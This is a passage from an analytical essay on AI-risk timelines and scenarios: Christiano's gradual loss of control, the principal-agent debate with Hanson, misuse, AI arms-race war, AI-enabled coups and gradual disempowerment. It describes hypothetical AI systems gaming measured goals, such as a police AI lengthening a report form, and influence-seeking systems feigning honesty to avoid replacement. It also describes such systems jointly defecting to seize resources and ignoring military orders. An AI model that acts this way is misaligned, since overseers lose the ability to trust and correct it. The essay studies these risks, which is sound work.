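Other forecasters expect slower progress. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) reproduces a graph of forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Over five years, its users' average estimate of the wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five.

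Ord also cites a much longer forecast from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the "full automation of remote work" is 2045. Even that is early by older standards. Ord notes that before ChatGPT, a wait of ten to twenty years counted as short, and people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years.

Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval is three to 100 years, and he recommends planning for the whole range. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

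The next table gives the savings hurdle for each central date, counting from late 2026. The dates refer to different milestones, so part of the disagreement over them is about definitions.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date | Hurdle at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | 1.05 |
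| Metaculus | AGI | About five years away | 1.3 |
| Ord | AI that doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 1.8 |
| Erdil | AI that fully automates remote work | 2045 | 2.5 |
| Hanson in 2019 | Human-level AI | 2119 or later | At least 93 |

The forecasters who expect slower progress have a poor recent record on AI capabilities. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the results of the previous eighteen months. Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in August 2025, and predicted there that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress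 most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The employment forecasts matter because Hanson has long recommended watching jobs. A forecaster can be far too pessimistic about how well AI would do on mathematics tests and still be roughly right about how quickly the economy changes. Todd gives a good reason to move the slower forecasts earlier, but his results don't show by how much.

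### If AI is close

If AI is three years away, early work has to beat saving by only 16%, and researchers can study systems that probably resemble the ones they are worried about. Hanson's two main reasons for waiting are then much weaker. But there also has to be something useful to do now, as one participant in *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of Hanson's 2022 post, rightly replies to another who argues that AI could appear within decades. A short wait also weakens some of Ord's reasons for starting early. A doctorate begun this autumn may not be finished by 2030, and a field that grows by 20% a year will be only 1.7 times as large in three years.

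Fast progress even creates a new reason to wait. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Self-reports like these are probably too high. But even if AI only doubles what safety researchers can do per dollar over the next year, a dollar saved for that year at 5% would buy 2.1 times as much research as a dollar spent now. Without the productivity gain, it would take about fifteen years of saving at 5% to achieve the same increase.

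AI tools that speed up safety research also speed up the people building more dangerous systems, so the year in which safety research becomes easiest may be the last year available for doing it. Some work also doesn't get much faster with better AI. Governments still have to negotiate with one another, and companies have to build secure data centres. Researchers will also need a way to tell whether they can trust safety research done by an AI that might be misaligned, and they can't leave all of that checking to the AI.

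Short timelines alone therefore most strongly support starting work that takes years and that AI can't speed up much. They give less reason to do research that next year's models could do in an afternoon. They also don't show that everyone already working on AI risk should rush. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for AI arriving early, but suspects that AI risk professionals may already be betting too heavily on it.

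### If the slower forecasts are right

Suppose instead that Erdil is right and AI can't do all remote work until 2045. A dollar saved now grows to $2.50 by then. If specific research done now is also only a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, saving the money for later research does 25 times as much good as spending it now. That is a very strong argument against spending heavily on research into the weaknesses of today's models, at least if nobody learns anything lasting from that research.

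Ord also thought it plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much as ordinary work, which would make it worth about four times as much as a saved dollar. In *Broad Timelines* he adds that people may be giving up too easily on projects that are slow to pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

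Even if the central estimate for AI's arrival is far off, there can be a real chance that it arrives early. Ord compares a government minister who picks whichever plausible date he prefers to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Someone who accepts the 2045 date but gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 still has a reason to fund some work on early arrival now because, as Cotton-Barratt argues, few people can do that work.

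Hanson's worry about false alarms is most serious in this slower world. Ord expects critics to dismiss people who named 2027 when the year passes without incident, even though *AI 2027* had presented it only as an illustration. Lifland and colleagues have now made 2027 an actual forecast. If they are wrong, people who warn about AI in the 2040s may find it harder to be taken seriously. Ord would prefer forecasters to give the whole range of dates they think plausible, which is less memorable but harder to discredit.

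## Misaligned AI that gains influence gradually

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario in which the danger builds gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The scenario has two parts, one about goals that are easy to measure and one about systems that seek influence. Christiano thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't consist of one malicious system surprising its creators and quickly overpowering humanity.

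### Getting what you measure

Trial and error works well when you can quickly measure whether you have succeeded. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what we can achieve on easily measured goals and on others, because it can search a vast number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal.

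Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 6,000. The city buys an AI system to plan patrols and handle reports, and judges it by the number of recorded burglaries. Better patrols would prevent 5% of burglaries, reducing the recorded number from 6,000 to 5,700. A longer reporting form would reduce it from 6,000 to 5,000, because only half of all victims would complete the form. By the city's measure, the longer form is more than three times as good as better patrols, even though it prevents no burglaries.

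In the second year a journalist exposes the form, and the city starts judging the system by a survey of how safe residents feel. The system learns that publicising arrests and playing down unsolved cases raises the score more easily than solving cases does. The city bans that too. By the sixth year the system also assigns officers, writes case files and investigates complaints. Human auditors can't keep up with it, so the city buys a second AI system to audit the first, and judges the auditor by how many complaints it closes. The police chief can still give orders, but everything she knows about crime comes from the systems she supervises.

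Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such failures and improving their measures, until that job also becomes too complicated for human reasoning. He thinks companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors' advisers would merely persuade them that their money was making a difference. People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, since many really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

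The researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more such measures and pursued them harder, while life has mostly improved. This is a serious objection here. Christiano would have to answer that people have so far been able to understand what they were measuring well enough to correct it, but eventually won't be. We can't tell from history whether he is right.

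### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of the story, some AI systems try to gain influence. Developers train AI by trying a huge number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will also score well, because good scores lead people to rely on it more. Suppose the city tests two new policing systems. One tries to reduce burglaries, while the other tries to extend its control over the police department and reduces burglaries only because the city would otherwise replace it. If both get the same score, the city can't tell which one to buy.

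Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which suggests that such systems could be common. But developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

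An influence-seeking system would then be hard to remove. If the city favours systems that seem honest, such a system has a reason to seem honest. Automated inspectors might help, but an inspector has to understand things that the system it inspects doesn't, and training the inspector could also produce influence-seeking.

As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, these systems behave well until they have more to gain by misbehaving. But Christiano's story involves many systems, and the timing depends on how fragile the world has become. Suppose a country can cope with losing 20% of its automated services by running them by hand. In normal times, a system that disobeys gains little, because people shut it down. But if a war or cyberattack has already disabled 15% of services, a few more failures would make recovery impossible. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from seizing resources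 than from staying useful. They could all start misbehaving at about the same time without coordinating, much as depositors empty a bank once they see others doing so.

Misaligned AI could also gain control quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any attempt to punish the disobedience would depend on similar systems.

Long before that, people might be unable to take back the work they had delegated. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the ship has sailed" once people have given their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop them from trying.

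A local intelligence explosion requires one AI to outgrow every other AI as well as humanity, but Christiano's scenario only requires AI systems in general to have a large advantage over people. Suppose ten companies have equally capable systems and none ever gets more than a few weeks ahead. No company gains a decisive strategic advantage, but human decisions could still come to matter very little. Competition might speed this up, since a company that waits for human approval of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. The short leads of recent years are evidence against a local explosion, but not against Christiano's scenario.

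### Firms, armies and states

Hanson thinks people already know how to live with things more capable than themselves. In his 2017 post he observed that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet remain largely under control. None has destroyed the world, and small organisations often thrive next to much larger ones. Outsiders can influence an organisation through elections, boards of directors and shareholder votes.

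Hanson stresses that people mostly manage this without approving an organisation's actions in advance or knowing its motives in detail. If a company cheats its customers, they can sue it or take their business elsewhere, and others may shun it for breaking social norms. Political coalitions can also exclude it and use government policy against it. He admits that these methods sometimes fail, since there have been wars and revolutions, but he sees no reason why AI should make them useless.

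However, organisations stay under control partly because they are made of people. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs thousands of soldiers to go along with him, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. A company's employees can report its crimes, and they think no faster than the officials who investigate them. An automated army or company would lack these protections unless somebody built in substitutes. Courts and regulators might also come to rely on AI.

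Hanson answered that AI systems would need law to keep the peace among themselves. Humans could live comfortably on their investments if the same law protected them, like people who retire to a well-run foreign country. Christiano replied that property rights aren't that secure. A group that does none of the work and controls none of the force depends on others continuing to find its property rights worth respecting.

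### What economists know about agents

Hanson made a more technical objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. Because their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can obtain extra pay, called an agency rent.

Suppose a project worth $100 succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't, and working hard costs him the equivalent of $10. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him $10 to work hard. But she can only see whether the project succeeds, so she offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. He works hard if 0.8*b* − 10 is at least 0.4*b*, so the bonus has to be at least $25. On average he receives $20, which gives him an agency rent of $10. The owner keeps $60, which is $10 less than she would with perfect monitoring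 but $20 more than if she paid no bonus and he slacked off.

The agent in this example is already perfectly rational. Hanson points out that economists typically assume infinitely smart agents and still find modest rents. Hidden information, noisy results and easy coordination among agents make the problem worse, but he knows of no finding that smarter agents are worse to employ. He doubts that a rich twelve-year-old, such as a king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom, would be better off with stupid advisers. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of what people delegate, so people who delegate twice as much would lose about twice as much but still gain overall. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of showing why.

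Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III in 1483 and probably had him killed. Armstrong argues that economists study agents whom strong institutions will punish for betrayal, and that these institutions might not restrain powerful AI. His examples show that agents sometimes betray their principals completely. But Armstrong adds that advisers have also deposed many adult rulers, and a reader replied that the relevant question is whether they deposed children more often. If they didn't, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability doesn't make betrayal more likely.

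Christiano had a better answer to Hanson's example, which was that he thought the child would suffer when the king next door got much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child would have to defer more and more to advisers whose decisions were too complex to follow. Each ruler might be right to hire the smartest advisers available, and both could still end up with little real control.

He also noted that economists usually model the principal as infinitely smart too. He expects the costs of having a less capable principal to resemble those of hidden information. In the project example, if careless work succeeded half the time, success would be weaker evidence of the agent's effort. The owner would have to raise the bonus to about $33, and the rent would grow from $10 to about $17. A cleverer agent would make things worse to the extent that his cleverness made his effort harder to judge. Hanson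 answered that some economists have modelled limited principals with fully rational agents and didn't find huge additional rents.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic research extensively and talked to several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. That is very little evidence for either side. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model such a principal but have mostly studied questions that don't require one.

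Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems could grow rich on ordinary rents while making humans richer too, as China's rise makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The danger would come from how the AI systems later used their wealth and influence. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, economists wouldn't count the shooting as an agency rent.

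Suppose AI systems start with control of 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 50% a year while human wealth grows by 25%. After about 25 years, the AI systems have as much wealth as humans. Humans are then more than 250 times as rich as they were at the start, but they control only half of the world's wealth, and their share is still falling.

Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano's response baffled him, because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the post. He saw the new version as an ordinary worry about the distribution of wealth. His confusion is understandable, given how much Christiano had written about manipulation and deception. But if ordinary rents are enough for Christiano's scenario, Hanson can't refute it by showing that rents are usually modest.

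Carlier and Davidson also observed that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do it would kill everyone. Economists might ignore such models because the conclusion is so obvious. Hanson had a good reply. He said that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if this caused many large failures, economists would have had strong reason to study it. That is some evidence that such failures are usually manageable when the agents are people, but much weaker evidence about agents that can find options no person has thought of.

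Other researchers have used the same branch of economics to explain why alignment is hard. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that the goals people give AI resemble contracts, which rarely cover every situation. A contract for a crop of peas, for example, may not specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. The AI that delegates the work, known as the principal, may then be several steps removed from any person who could check the result.

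### Would people fix it while AI was still weak?

Misaligned systems could remain in use even if AI becomes powerful gradually, which should give people years to notice and repair them. Rohin Shah, the researcher who expected few large jumps in AI progress, wrote that even if people could see that a weak system was misaligned, they would probably not find it easy to fix, and it might be aligned well enough to remain useful. For example, a company might have a purchasing system that saves it $50 million a year but wastes $5 million on suppliers that the system favours for reasons nobody understands. The company would have good reason to keep using it, as would others with similar systems, and these systems may become more capable every year.

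Shah nevertheless expected people to solve the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he gave an extremely rough estimate of 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists (people who prioritize the far future). His main reason was that gradual progress would let AI researchers fix problems as they arose. He also thought more capable systems might be easier to understand because they would use concepts closer to human ones.

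One sceptic doubted that researchers would fix the underlying problem. He argued that researchers building image generators tended to try things until the pictures looked good, and that some popular systems failed to produce whole categories of images. Shah replied that this flaw did little harm because users mostly wanted good pictures. He didn't think developers would ignore compelling evidence that any system above a certain size would kill everyone. That seems right, but Christiano's scenario is dangerous partly because the evidence might never be that clear.

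Shah's 90% estimate also applied only to extinction caused by AI that works against humans, not to a gradual loss of control in which everyone survived. He admitted that his confidence rested mostly on a general faith in humanity, and that nobody had a good detailed account of how people would solve the problem. Even a 10% chance of extinction would be a very good reason to work on the problem at some point.

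Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind AGI safety head doubts catastrophic AI risk by default*, a short summary of a recent interview, he still considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default. He thinks current systems are more likely to pursue short-term rewards than the ambitious, long-term goals they would need to take over the world. His view is reassuring about systems that seek influence, but much less so about the first part of Christiano's story, where the police system does its damage by pursuing short-term rewards.

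Adamczewski named Katja Grace alongside Christiano as a proponent of the gradual argument, but she has since published strong objections to its assumptions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple reflexes. It reliably achieves a goal without looking for strange new ways to do so or trying to acquire power. More capable systems might similarly plan how to make Walmart profitable without trying to control the world. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules, and they may want the same from AI. Grace accepts that businesses would probably choose more independent systems than would be best for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

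Grace also objects that an AI's values may not have to match ours exactly. People already differ in their values, and if an AI's values fell within the human range, its influence over the future might be no worse than other people's. When AI learns to draw faces from examples, it almost never leaves out the nose, so it might also learn human values well enough. Grace notes that this argument would fail if training produced an AI that only pretended to share those values.

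Her first objection weakens the argument about systems that seek influence, though it depends on what developers choose to build. Neither objection does much to resolve the measurement problem, since the city's system could choose a longer form without any ambition. A system trained to imitate a good police chief might end up with values close to the chief's, but one trained to reduce recorded burglaries could learn that goal perfectly and still do harm.

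### A reason to care, or a reason to start now

If influence-seeking systems fail together and people can't recover, the harm is obviously great. The slower ending, in which humans might be richer than ever but have little say over the future, is harder to judge. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence and not just the total amount. Hanson could accept a comfortable retirement for humans. Someone who wants human values to guide the far future would see the same outcome as an enormous loss. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, a number he said he had made up, and more than that if AI comes soon.

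Much of the harm would also fall on outsiders. Hanson is right that a firm suffers when it loses control of its AI, but it would bear only a small part of the damage if society became unable to recover. Suppose 10,000 firms each use a flawed system that independently adds a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable failure. No firm would give up $45 million a year to remove such a small risk, but together the firms create a risk of about 1%. Carlier and Davidson suspect that fierce competition, for example in wartime, could make it rational for each principal to take risks that leave humanity worse off.

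Early leverage is the hardest of the three tests for this scenario to pass. Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano's argument "wasn't exactly an argument that we need to do effort early". He had ended his own essay by saying that even unusually severe agency problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details. Hanson's criticism of the 2019 post is correct. Christiano explained why the outcome would be bad and why people might struggle to prevent it, but he didn't show that a year of work in 2019 would achieve more than a year of work later. In his AI Impacts interview, Christiano did say that having people work on the problem now could easily remove "a big chunk" of the expected loss, but he gave little argument there for that opinion.

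The best argument for starting early is that delegation may be hard to reverse. Suppose a country becomes unable to govern without AI twelve years after it first makes serious use of it in government. If researchers need eight years to find a reliable test for influence-seeking, and replacing faulty systems takes another five, the research has to start a year before delegation does. But if serious delegation begins in 2100, the research could start in 2099. A local intelligence explosion would be a reason to prepare now if it could happen in any year, but a gradual loss of control doesn't give people that reason.

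In 2019, someone who thought powerful AI was a century away could accept Christiano's scenario and still put off working on AI risk. Waiting is much harder to defend in late 2026, when AI systems already lead part of the research at a major AI company. If such systems take over a large share of other important work in the next few years, people should already be working out how to check them.

Gradual change lets researchers learn from real systems, so Hanson's preference for waiting until the details are known is still sensible for some technical work. But it is a poor reason to delay measures that become more expensive as dependence on AI grows. For example, a city that replaces its 300 human dispatchers with AI could keep 30 of them practicing the job for a tenth of the old payroll. If it lets them all go and finds ten years later that it needs them, it will have to rebuild the service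 without anyone who remembers how to run it.

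## Misuse, war, concentrated power and the drift of values

If every AI system did exactly what its users wanted, Christiano's influence-seeking systems would no longer be a danger, but other dangers would remain, and none of them requires one project to outgrow the rest of the world. The users would still include terrorists, rival governments and politicians who want to stay in office for life. Even people with good intentions could give so much work to obedient machines that their own wishes stopped mattering much.

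In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson gives a general reason for staying calm about such dangers. He observes that people mostly help and hurt one another through roles, such as employer and worker, criminal and police officer, or one army and another, and he expects AI to do the same as it takes over these roles. Competition usually limits the harm, because workers can leave a bad employer and other armies can oppose an aggressive one. Hanson therefore asks why AI would make competition much less effective, especially when people will have AI advisers of their own.

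### Misuse

Competition offers little protection against somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Lack of skill has probably stopped more of these people than fear of retaliation has. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

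The best test of this in biology is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

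These results are only mildly reassuring, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). They warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

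Developers also publish risk ratings for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. Only "Critical" is higher on its scale. Anthropic assesses in its system cards whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies are rating their own products, and they rate what a model could do rather than how criminals have used it.

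A modest improvement in attackers' chances matters much less than a large one. Suppose 200 people seriously try to start a pandemic over the next decade, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%. That rises to about 0.3% if AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 18% if it makes each a hundred times as likely. The trial is decent evidence against the hundredfold figure for novices using mid-2025 models, but not for trained biologists or 2028 models.

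The harm could be great, and nearly all of it would fall on people who had nothing to do with the AI. Hanson's preferred remedy, liability insurance, would help only up to a point. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion and the developer was worth $1 trillion, victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses from the developer, and even less from the attacker.

Early work on misuse can also achieve more than early work on many technical problems, because some defences don't depend on how the AI works. A factory that can make vaccines quickly takes years to build, and it is useful whichever model an attacker uses. Governments have to decide in advance whether developers may publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall every copy afterwards. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so models with similar capabilities may become widely available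 soon after a closed model receives a worrying risk rating.

### A war over who gets there first

A government that expects a rival to gain a huge lead in AI might attack while it still has a chance of winning, a temptation the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. If AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much AI it could run. AI might also produce weapons that upset nuclear deterrence. The weaker government wouldn't know exactly what was coming, but might believe it would soon be too late to act.

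Suppose two states are in a dispute with stakes worth 100, and each would lose 15 by going to war, whoever won. Today each has an even chance of winning, so either can expect 50 − 15, or 35, from a war. Both would do better to split the stakes equally. But suppose one of them will soon have AI that gives it a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 90 − 15, or 75, from a war, so it would refuse any settlement worth less. Its rival could then get at most 25, and would do better to fight today for 35.

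The state with the better AI programme would also prefer to avoid a war today, since fighting would get it only 35 and an equal split would get it 50. It would promise to keep splitting the stakes equally, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the AI. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that social scientists' models of conflict rarely predict war as the default, even between parties with very different power and goals. The two states above can likewise reach a settlement whether their odds of winning are 50–50 or 90–10, as long as those odds stay the same. They risk war because the odds are about to shift a long way. With these numbers, the weaker state gains from attacking only if AI will raise its rival's chance of winning above 80%.

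Nuclear weapons make an attack much less attractive. If each side would lose 40 in a war, fighting today is worth only 10 to the weaker state, while a settlement after the shift could still give it up to 50. AI is therefore most likely to cause a war if governments expect it to bring both a decisive lead and a way around nuclear deterrence. No government has started a war over AI, so the only evidence for this danger is models like this one and comparisons with earlier weapons.

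Sabotage is a less drastic option. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to disable any project that aims at dominance. Israel similarly bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a full-scale war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An AI project would also be harder to find than a reactor, and a government might attack one after overestimating its danger.

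States can also endanger one another without fighting. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect countries that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind those that give more power to AI. A general who doubts that an automated defence system is ready may still approve it if he thinks a rival will have one within a year.

A war between great powers could do enormous harm, and most of the victims would have had no say in developing the AI. Early work matters because expectations about AI can be enough to start such a war. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the worst disruptions may come from people's reactions to an approaching breakthrough, not only from the AI itself. Diplomats who wait until the decisive system exists could therefore be too late.

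Treaties also take years to negotiate, but that alone doesn't justify starting many decades early. If neither side expects decisive AI for a century, neither has a reason to attack, and a treaty signed now would probably collapse for other reasons before anyone needed it.

### Rulers who need fewer people

In the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it easier to seize power because it could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need.

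If a plot needs 1,000 officers and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only ten officers, that chance rises to about 90%. Real plotters choose people they trust and tell most soldiers very little, which is why coups have often succeeded, but needing fewer people would still improve their chances.

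The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order military AI that obeys him rather than the law. A developer could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the government later uses for its army, police and intelligence services. Or a few people at a leading company could keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons and find weaknesses in the government's computers. This last route works much better if the company has a large lead over other developers. Loyal military systems don't require a lead, since a government can buy them.

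Solving alignment wouldn't prevent any of this, and it could make a coup easier, because a usurper would want AI soldiers that follow orders perfectly. An attempted coup could also put a secretly misaligned AI in power instead of the plotters. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes, the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily ask other people to keep it under control.

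Hanson doesn't see why he should worry more about someone else losing an army to an AI than to a group of humans, and thinks the usual methods of preventing coups are good enough. He is right that coups are a familiar problem, but those methods rely heavily on the people whom AI would replace. Kulveit and colleagues add that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and that the possibility of an uprising has restrained the worst abuses. Foreign armies might still restrain a dictator with an automated army, but they rarely rescue another country's citizens from their government.

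A coup in a small country would be terrible but local, while one in a country with nuclear weapons and much of the world's computing power could affect everybody. The resulting regime could also last far longer than past dictatorships, since an automated police force doesn't age or stop obeying orders.

Early work on this danger can be unusually effective. Before an army buys AI systems, a legislature can require that they refuse illegal orders and let several independent groups inspect them for hidden loyalties. Once a president has an army that obeys only him, the legislature can't enforce such a law. Legislators can also write these rules without predicting exactly how future AI will work. The inspections require technical knowledge, so some of that work has to wait until the systems exist, but legislators can decide now whom the systems should obey.

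### Loss of influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a coup, a war or a disobedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to function, so they have to keep enough people alive, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work that people do now.

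In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A coffee company's customers have money to spend mostly because they or their relatives work. If AI did nearly all the work, that money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. The company might then earn more by supplying data centres than by selling coffee.

Automation would also change governments by making them less dependent on taxes from workers. Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by a tenth of its workers could cost it 6% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If automation reduces the share from wages to 5%, the same strike would cost it 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and give them less say.

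They expect attempts to solve one part of the problem to make another part worse. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and give everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or the taxes on it. Giving the government power over AI-made propaganda would protect people from manipulation by companies, but it would also make it easier for the government to manipulate them.

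The process could start before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to replace radiologists may decide not to become one, and hospitals may stop paying to train them. Ten years later, the shortage would be a reason to use AI, even if the forecast was wrong.

Unlike a takeover by misaligned AI, this could happen without any system seeking power, deceiving anyone or disobeying. A company's purchasing AI could cut costs and a police AI could reduce crime, both as instructed, while people as a whole lost the ability to influence either institution. Making each system obey its owner therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

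Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how much influence people can keep without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one after it became rich. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people still run Norway's police, courts and army, and that there has not yet been a state that needs almost no one's work. Still, the example suggests that people can keep their influence if they have strong institutions before their country becomes rich, which is a reason to build those institutions early.

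### Many small failures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual process that ends more violently. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

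Her example is set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, criminals have learned to attack household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and because nobody trusts official information, governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

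In this story, the harm comes from many AI systems with ordinary flaws and malicious users. It spreads unevenly, through the services each system affects, whereas a superintelligent system could reach all of them at once. Each failure also makes the next harder to repair. The result would look very different from the future that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy might boom while people lose influence over it.

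Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local problem can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. But COVID-19 is also evidence of resilience, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year. Her scenario shows how a collapse could spread, but gives much less reason to think it would be permanent.

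Jedlička criticises both accounts more broadly for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that would make things better. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little opposition, when in reality people would form movements, go on strike and elect different governments. Local opposition has already led developers to cancel data centres in the United States.

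This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that competitors would displace anyone who resisted. But they don't estimate whether that pressure would be stronger than the opposition, and nobody else seems to know. Jedlička expects the opposition to include serious social conflict, and a society that avoided a slow loss of influence by having a civil war over automation might be no better off.

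Kasirzadeh's scenario would clearly do great harm, but the more prosperous version of gradual disempowerment is as hard to judge as the slower ending of Christiano's story. In both cases, the firms that use AI would bear only a small part of the harm.

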